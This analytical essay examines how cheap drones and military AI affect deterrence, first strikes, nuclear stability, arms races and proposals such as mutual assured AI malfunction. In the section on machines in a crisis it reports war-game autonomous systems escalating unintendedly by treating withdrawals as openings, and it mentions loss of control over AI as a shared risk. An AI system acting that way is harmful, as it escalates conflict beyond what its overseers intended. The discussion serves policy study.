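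The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) notes that small states have favoured denial. Denial requires lethal forces at or near the place the enemy would attack, and the enemy must know about them. Drones already on Taiwan would meet the first condition much better than drones on Guam. In Nakao's model (*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, 2019), punishment raises the attacker's costs in proportion to the forces the defender assigns to it, while denial has a disproportionate effect, much like extra missiles in the salvo model.

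*First-strike advantage* is how much better a side does by attacking first than by being attacked first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat it separately from the balance between attack and defence, which depends on how much each side gets for its investment. A country can be almost impossible to conquer and still lose all its missiles if it waits. Two such countries might go to war although neither wanted to, because each feared that the other was about to fire. (Preventive war is different, since there a state attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger later.)

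### What survives a surprise attack

In a simple example, two sides have ten missile launchers each. Every launcher has three accurate missiles, can intercept one incoming missile, and is destroyed by a single hit. The side that fires first sends 30 missiles and the other side stops 10. The remaining 20 are twice as many as needed to destroy all ten launchers, so the other side has none left to fire back.

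Even a side with only seven launchers could destroy all ten of its opponent's by firing first, so the weaker side may also be tempted to strike first. Davis notes that Wayne Hughes found the same for fleets, a lesson often shortened to "Fire effectively first."

Now suppose that each side splits its force into 30 small launchers, each with one missile and a third of an interception. A first strike destroys 20 of them and leaves 10. The survivors fire 10 missiles, but the attacker can make 10 interceptions and loses nothing. Smaller launchers alone have not made the attack any more costly for the attacker. The result changes if each side can find only half of the other's launchers:

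| Each side's force | Launchers that survive | Missiles fired back | Missiles that get through | Attacker's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large launchers, all found | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 30 small launchers, all found | 10 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 30 small launchers, half found | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 of 30 |
| 10 large launchers, half found | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 of 10 |

Hiding launchers matters at least as much as having many of them. If each side has ten large launchers and hides half, each loses five no matter who fires first, so striking first gives no advantage.

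Numbers still make retaliation more dependable. If each launcher has the same chance of staying hidden, independently of the others, an attacker is less likely to escape retaliation when facing thirty small launchers than when facing ten large ones. Small launchers should also be easier to hide. But a state that keeps its thousands of drones at a few known bases gets none of this protection.

### Can AI find everything?

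People have predicted for decades that sensors would soon reveal everything on a battlefield. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) quotes a military leader in the 1990s who promised that it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface within the first quarter of this century. That period is over, but in March 2026 nobody detected the drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The paper also quotes a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, which claims that there will be "nowhere to hide" once quantum sensors and other new technologies are in service.

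RAND's 2026 study of AI and warfare disagrees, mainly because sensor reports are hard to combine and, according to ScienceBlog, decoys are cheap. Suppose a satellite, a radar and a drone's camera each report ten vehicles. To combine these, software has to decide which three reports belong to each vehicle, and there are about 13 trillion ways to match them. Ten convincing decoys raise the number to about 6 followed by 36 zeros.

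Software doesn't have to try every combination. With two sensors, a well-known method finds the best match quickly. With three or more, the general problem is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that no known method solves every case quickly.

The hardness result limits finders less than it seems to. It concerns the most difficult cases, whereas three trucks many miles apart are easy to match, and nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. Most importantly, an attacker doesn't need to find every launcher. If software finds 24 of the 30 small launchers, the first strike still destroys 20 and the attacker can still stop every missile fired in return.

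Missing information is a better reason to doubt that AI will find everything. No amount of computing can locate a launcher that has stayed in a tunnel where no sensor could see it. Geist and Blumenthal add that current methods of combining sensor data work fairly well when there is little clutter but get much worse in difficult conditions, which a hider can create deliberately. The hider also knows where its own forces are and can use that knowledge to train software to generate convincing false signals.

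Decoys can protect launchers that the enemy has seen. Suppose that 30 decoys stand among the 30 small launchers and the attacker can't tell them apart. The 20 missiles that get past the defences destroy only about 10 launchers. The other 20 launchers fire back, and 10 of their missiles get through. If the attacker's software recognises four-fifths of the decoys, only about three missiles get through. Precise mass can also partly defeat deception, because decoys lose their value if the attacker has enough cheap weapons to hit everything that might be a launcher.

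Fooling AI also seems to be harder in the real world than in a laboratory. A 2022 RAND study found that images designed to hide objects from recognition software are difficult to use in practice, because the designer must know a lot about the software. Combining different kinds of sensor makes AI even harder to fool. But simpler tricks are often cheaper and work better. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army is training in several of them. Its troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to flood enemy computers with noise. They also practise spotting their own systems' mistakes.

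AI will probably find large forces more reliably than single launchers. Davis doubts that the battlefield will ever be transparent, because of bad weather, jamming and deception, but he expects it to be extremely difficult to gather a large force unseen. That difficulty helps deterrence by denial, because only the invader has to gather a large force. Whatever AI can do, an enemy already knows where the runways are, so states that depend on a few airfields and large ships have the most to lose by waiting.

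### Conventional threats to nuclear forces

Better detection is most dangerous if it threatens the weapons a state relies on to answer a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how this might happen. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers on land, and sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. AI would combine their reports quickly enough for accurate conventional weapons to hit the launchers and submarines.

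The article also gives reasons to doubt that such an attack would work. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, send each location to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moved. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 6 kilometres in ten minutes. Underwater drones are too small to carry much power, and communication with them is difficult.

The attacker would also need to be almost perfect. If a state has 50 mobile nuclear launchers and each attack on one has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 50 is only 8 percent. Even if each attack has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is about 60 percent. Few leaders would accept those odds in peacetime, but one who thought nuclear war was about to start anyway might.

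But leaders who fear losing their missiles or their command system within hours may plan to launch on warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to launch, even if that fear is mistaken. The article predicts that states confident they can retaliate will take fewer such risks with AI, and suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. Better American or Chinese conventional weapons could therefore make a smaller nuclear power's forces more dangerous to everyone.

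### Do larger forces favour attack or defence?

Cheap weapons let both sides field many more units. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this increase alone can change whether attack or defence has the advantage. Their model of an invasion can be illustrated with a front that has ten points where the attacker might break through. Each point has room for one unit of force, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to get through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can.

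If both sides have *x* units, and *x* is a whole number no greater than 5, the force that breaks through is

*x* × (1 − 2*x*/10).

| Units on each side | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force that breaks through | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Doubling both forces from one unit to two helps the attacker, who can exploit more gaps. Doubling them again to four helps the defender, who is then strong nearly everywhere. The attack also depends on surprise. If drones show the defender where each of two attacking units has gathered, the defender can place a unit opposite each one and block the attack.

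Missile attacks follow a different pattern. If an attacker fires *A* missiles, each with a chance *Q* of hitting if nothing stops it, and the defender fires *D* interceptors, each with a chance *P* of stopping its target, then

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent success rate, 4 missiles get through in an attack of 100, and 40 get through in an attack of 1,000. The number keeps growing as long as the attacker adds missiles and the defender adds interceptors in the same proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

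Drone swarms could follow either pattern. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm might close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". When they wrote, the military swarms they knew of were unarmed, but the war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence. The front has barely moved while both sides have used millions of short-range drones, as the invasion model would predict for large forces. Long-range drones keep getting through to cities, as in the missile model. *Drone Wars Endgame*, a forum post updated in December 2025, also predicts that autonomous drones will favour dug-in troops if the two sides are fairly evenly matched.

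Cheap drones may make land harder to take and cities easier to hit. A small state could use the first effect for deterrence by denial and the second for deterrence by punishment. But its enemy could bomb it for months without invading, and more wars might take that form.

Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. If so, drones that stop invasions should make war less likely. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* agrees that a strong advantage for defence is best, but finds that a moderate advantage for attack is worse than a large one. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and cheap. When the advantage is moderate, states must spend heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do break out are large. Drones that weakened attackers without stopping them could therefore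 leave states worse off. The war in Ukraine, which has been long and expensive, may be an example.

### Misjudging a rival's strength

States can go to war because both expect to win, and at least one of them is wrong. AI makes this mistake easier, because satellites can photograph a drone factory but not the quality of its software. If a rival has 10,000 drones with a hit rate anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, they could score anywhere from 2,000 to 8,000 hits. A software update could also move the rival from one figure to the other overnight. States should find it easier to judge each other's strength where numbers decide wars than where software does, although a warehouse can hide a lot of small drones.

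Deception adds to the problem. Geist and Blumenthal expect a more nervous world in which states can't tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. Even honest efforts to build trust might fail, because each side would suspect the other of faking them. Hiding helps stability by protecting the launchers a state needs for retaliation, but harms it by concealing how strong the state is. A state could avoid some of that harm by letting rivals count its launchers in peacetime while keeping their wartime positions secret.

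Software is harder to demonstrate safely. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* examines why states reveal some new military capabilities and conceal others. Demonstrating drones that can find ships without a radio link might deter an invasion fleet, but it would also let the enemy study the drones and prepare decoys.

In 2023 the same think tank, CSIS, tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. In *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security advised an imaginary state, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups, only one of which knew how much AI Purple used. Purple's moves were fixed in advance and became more aggressive each round.

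The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall responses to the initial crisis or in their ratings of the nuclear risk, but players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of action more often, 10 times to the other group's 4. In the last round, after large conventional attacks on both Green and its ally, players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional strikes. They argued that hitting hard would end the fighting sooner.

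CSIS's game was too small to support its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With about 15 people in each group, a test would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25 percent of one group choosing an option and 75 percent of the other. It could easily have missed smaller effects on the early crisis. CSIS says it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States. The one clear difference between the groups is worrying because it appeared after fighting had begun, when restraint mattered most.

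### Fewer soldiers at risk

A government that can attack with machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, which lowers *C* and should make war easier to start. The logic is sound, but there is little direct evidence on how large the effect is. The United States fought Iran from the air with few casualties of its own, but nobody can tell whether it would have held back if more Americans had been likely to die. Even if few soldiers die, a leader still has to consider missile attacks on cities, lost trade and the chance of defeat.

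Replacing soldiers with machines may also weaken some defences. An ally sometimes stations a small force on a border as a *tripwire*. The force is too weak to stop an invasion, but an attacker would have to kill some of its soldiers, which would probably bring the ally into the war. A destroyed robot gives the ally much less reason to fight. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which drew on a war game, suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment.

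Both findings could be right, depending on what the force is for. Robots are poor tripwires, but a thousand drones that can sink an invasion fleet deter by denial, which doesn't depend on having crews aboard.

### Machines in a crisis

In RAND's game, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Zach Hughes (2020), a US Air Force pilot, describes the game in more detail in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*. When a player withdrew forces to calm the crisis, the machines tended to treat this as an opening to exploit. When a player moved forces forward to show determination, the machines tended to treat this as an imminent threat and open fire. The players also had to work out how their own machines might misinterpret their actions.

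The designers of a war game decide how its machines behave, so these results show what could happen rather than how often it would. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that results from war games with AI players are only anecdotal until researchers calibrate those players. *Algorithmic Stability* suggests that AI might be too slow to predict war, because wars are rare in its training data. That may be true of software that advises a president, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that has seconds to classify an approaching object as hostile or not.

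Real accidents are better evidence. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes how the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were involved in both decisions, but automation was part of the reason they didn't understand what the system was doing. CNAS expects drone swarms to make supervision even harder, because each side will need more autonomy to keep up with the other. Hughes adds that a person who must approve each shot may accept whatever the machine recommends when under time pressure.

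Large numbers make accidents more likely. Suppose that every armed drone or aircraft on patrol has a 1-in-100,000 chance each day of attacking something by mistake. Over a 30-day crisis, a force of 100 would have about a 3 percent chance of at least one such attack, and a force of 10,000 would have about a 95 percent chance. To keep the risk at 3 percent, the larger force would need weapons that make mistakes a hundredth as often. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Drones running the same software might instead patrol safely for weeks and then all make the same mistake at once, which the other side could easily take for a planned attack.

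*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War one for incidents at sea. Governments would share information about how they deploy these weapons. This would help a government explain an accident, as long as the other side's weapons had not already fired back.

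## Does the answer give states a reason to race?

States that agree on how to handle accidents with autonomous weapons could still compete to build better software or more drones. Whether they have good reason to depends on how much a lead would help in a war and how soon a rival could match it.

### What a lead buys

Under the square law, a force with *k* times the quality can match an enemy √*k* times as numerous, so weapons that are 50 percent more lethal offset only 22 percent more enemy units. Under the linear law, they offset 50 percent more units.

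A state that expects the square law to hold has more reason to race in production than in software. Building 10 percent more drones would raise its strength by 21 percent, while making each drone 10 percent more lethal would raise it by only 10 percent. Under the linear law, either change would raise strength by 10 percent, so the state should choose whichever costs less. That will often be software if the state already builds millions of drones.

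Missile exchanges can give both sides a much stronger reason to race. Suppose each side has ten launchers, and each launcher has three accurate missiles and can intercept two incoming ones. One hit destroys a launcher. If both sides fire all their missiles at once, each side stops 20 of the 30 fired at it, and the remaining 10 destroy all its launchers. If better software lets one side intercept three missiles per launcher, it stops all 30 and loses nothing, while its rival still loses all ten launchers.

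The rival can undo this by adding two launchers. It then fires 36 missiles, of which six get through, and stops 24 of the 30 fired at it. The side with better software has four launchers left and the rival has six. When forces are this close to a threshold, a small addition by either side can reverse the result. Neither side can be sure of its interception rate before a war, so both will want a safety margin, and each will see the other's margin as a threat.

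### How long a lead lasts

If the chance of war is 2 percent a year, the chance that war breaks out during a one-off, three-month software lead is about 0.5 percent. Such a lead is worth little unless the state that has it starts the war. A stock of drones usually stays useful for longer, although designs go out of date.

A state might instead stay three months ahead indefinitely by improving as fast as its rivals copy. Its lead would then be

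*k* = 2^(time lag / doubling time),

where the doubling time is how long the technology takes to double what one weapon achieves. If that takes a year, a three-month lag gives a lead of 1.19, which offsets only 9 percent more enemy units under the square law. If it takes three months, the lead is 2 and offsets 41 percent more. If it takes one month, the lead is 8, enough to hold off an enemy with 2.8 times as many units.

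Rivals' ability to copy each other's advances makes a race pointless only while progress is fairly slow. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own improvement has a reason to care about a lead of a few months. But an eightfold lead would have to come from new kinds of weapon or faster factories, since better aim alone can't keep doubling a drone's hit rate.

Even a very large lead in AI may not let a state conquer a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI would change this only if it enabled either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect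 defence against them. Nobody could test either one beforehand, and the other side could respond in many ways, such as hiding submarines in large lakes or smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities.

If Fearon is right, the United States and China have much less reason to race for general AI out of fear of each other. His argument does not apply to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that an early lead could help a state seize or hold territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also suggests that the largest military gain may go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry far more productive, in which case states racing in AI would also be competing in production.

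### What rivals can count

States can limit a race only if they can check what the others are doing. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that checking is easy for ships and aircraft, because military ones look different from civilian ones, but very hard for AI. An inspector would need to see a model's algorithms and training data, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

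By this test, a production race is easier to control only where the weapons are large. Analysts can use satellite images to count warships in a shipyard, but not FPV drones, which hundreds of Ukrainian companies assemble from small motors and cameras. AI may also make some large weapons harder to recognise, since a warship without a crew needs no cabins and could look like a cargo vessel. Data centres are visible, but an outsider can't tell from the building whether its chips are training software for drones or for online shops.

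When rival states can't count each other's weapons, they have to guess, and a cautious planner guesses high. If each of two states thinks the other builds between two and six million drones a year, and each prepares for the worst, both will build six million, even if neither wants a lead.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. They cite a Cold War precedent. Long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in much the same way in the 1960s, but by the 1970s governments had moved the missiles into underground silos, which made them easy to tell apart from the rockets.

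Missile silos are a weaker precedent for watermarks than they seem, because silos protect missiles and governments had their own reasons to build them, while a watermark does nothing for its owner in a war. A state could also keep an unmarked copy of its software. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their plan works only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage. The advantage could plausibly stay that limited if the technology takes a year to double what a weapon can do, but not if it takes a month.

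### Attacking before falling behind

A state that expects to lose a race might attack while it is still strong. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational states might fight such a preventive war even though both would prefer a deal. Even if the rising state promises not to exploit its future strength, its rival has no reason to believe it, because nothing will stop the rising state from demanding more once it is strong. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. The weakening state may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later.

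In his model, the rising state has a chance *p*₁ of winning a war this year and *p*₂ from next year on. War costs the declining state *c*, measured in years' worth of whatever the two are disputing, and *δ* is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. It attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

If *δ* is 0.9, permanent control of the prize is worth ten times as much as one year's control. Suppose the chances of winning are even today and the harm from war would equal the value of one year's control. The declining state attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise above about 57 percent. If the harm would exceed the value of four years' control, it never attacks, because even giving up the whole prize from next year would be better than fighting. Leaders would consider the harm from a nuclear war far greater than that, unless they believed that their state's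 survival was already at stake.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power drive several kinds of war, including preventive war. In the example above, a rival whose chance of winning rose from 50 to 52 percent in a year would not provoke an attack. Factories take time to build, so production leads usually grow slowly enough for rivals to adjust their bargains, but an AI breakthrough might not leave time to adjust.

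Powell describes another path to war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring its rival forever with the cost of removing the threat. If the state discounts the future at 5 percent a year, spending an extra 1 percent of its output on deterrence every year is equivalent to spending 20 percent of a year's output today. A war that cost less than that could look like the better option, provided it ended the threat. A long and expensive arms race could therefore lead to war even if neither side gained a lead.

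Germany's decisions in 1914 illustrate the commitment problem. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

A rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of its advantage. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Copying AI has a similar effect without anyone's consent. If China can match an American model within months, it loses little by waiting. Export controls that cut China off completely would remove that reassurance, a drawback to weigh against their benefits.

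The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war before one state develops it is significant. Horowitz is more sceptical in his interview with ChinaTalk. He says an attacker would have to believe that AGI changes everything at a single moment, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows what to hit and when. He doubts all three. He adds that states have almost never started a war like this during a calm period, and that the target in this case would have nuclear weapons.

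Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that China might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first. It could then steal or copy the results and try to put them to use faster. Bombing American laboratories would undermine this plan, because China would be relying on their results.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

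Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, want to use the threat of preventive action as a deterrent, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

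IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that this will happen from the claim that it should. The prediction is right only if China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China acts to prevent that, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. If each step had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the prediction would have a 34 percent chance of being right.

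In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that the threat isn't credible. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear threshold for attacking, and doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a similar difficulty.

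Mistakes would add up quickly. Suppose each side reviews the other's progress once a month, with a 1 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that the rival is about to break away. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm on either side is about 70 percent. The rival might forgive the mistaken sabotage of a training run, but probably not the mistaken bombing of a data centre.

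Mazarr also argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Deterrence held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be always ready to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to MAIM, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. MAIM would then depend on missile threats alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

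Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats stable. This is their best argument, but it depends on leaders seeing the race as a reason to threaten sabotage, and Mazarr finds little sign so far that they do. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

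Mazarr instead proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up in AI and making their own societies harder to disrupt. The promise has the same commitment problem as any other, but a state can protect its data centres without trusting or threatening anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, whoever gets to AGI first. Resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, though, because MAIM depends on data centres being vulnerable to attack.

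### Would both sides rather stop?

Analysts often describe the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND study, starts from this game, with the United States and China as players. In its model, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse.

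The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who will meet again can usually punish cheating and so learn to cooperate. The example of two gunmen in Fearon's 1995 article suggests a possible reason, which is that players can't build trust over many rounds if the first betrayal kills one of them.

In Root's final version, racing also adds to dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Cooperation then becomes possible. The following made-up payoffs show how. In the last two columns, each state that races creates a risk that costs both states 2:

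| A state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival holds back, shared risk | Rival races, shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Race | 9 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Without the shared risk, a state always does better by racing. With it, a state does best by copying its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this second case a *trust dilemma* and think it describes superintelligence better than the first. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race should also expect the race to risk a great-power war and loss of control of the AI.

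The shared risk applies much more to advanced AI models than to drones. Building another million FPV drones does not endanger the country that builds them in the way that an AI beyond anyone's control might. A drone race is therefore closer to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and fear of a common disaster is unlikely to stop it.

Two essays in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether speed makes the AI race more dangerous. Miles Brundage thinks competition pushes companies and governments to neglect safety, which raises the risk for everyone. Sarah Kreps thinks states are most likely to misjudge each other while nobody knows who is close to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument is weakest on openness, because a state in a hurry has good reasons to hide what it is doing.

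Leaders' beliefs about a first-mover advantage seem to matter a great deal. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

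Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The exercises can't prove that these beliefs caused the choices, because participants brought the beliefs with them, and those who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. Still, the pattern supports Mueller's advice that the leading state should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces.

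### Three policies from autumn 2026

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. The target for it to begin work is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command will probably speed up the race to produce and use drones, since scattered programmes and slow adoption have held the United States back more than a lack of good software.

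On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

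Rules on autonomous weapons could restrict what a weapon may do without a person's approval, but they would not limit how many drones a state builds or how capable its AI models are. Compliance would also be hard to check, because whether a drone waits for a pilot's approval depends on its software, which its owner can change overnight. The rules might slow the spread of fully autonomous weapons among states that intend to comply, but an army whose links to its drones were heavily jammed would have a strong reason to break them.

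The United States and China have also begun to talk. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

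An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it gives neither side a reason to build less. Of these three policies, the talks have the best chance of slowing the race in AI models, because the two leading countries are both in them and share the risk of losing control. The two countries would first have to agree on something they can count, such as large data centres or advanced chips. To slow the race in production, they could start with warships and large robot aircraft, which each side can already see. Small drones would be the last weapons they could limit, and both are likely to want many more of them.
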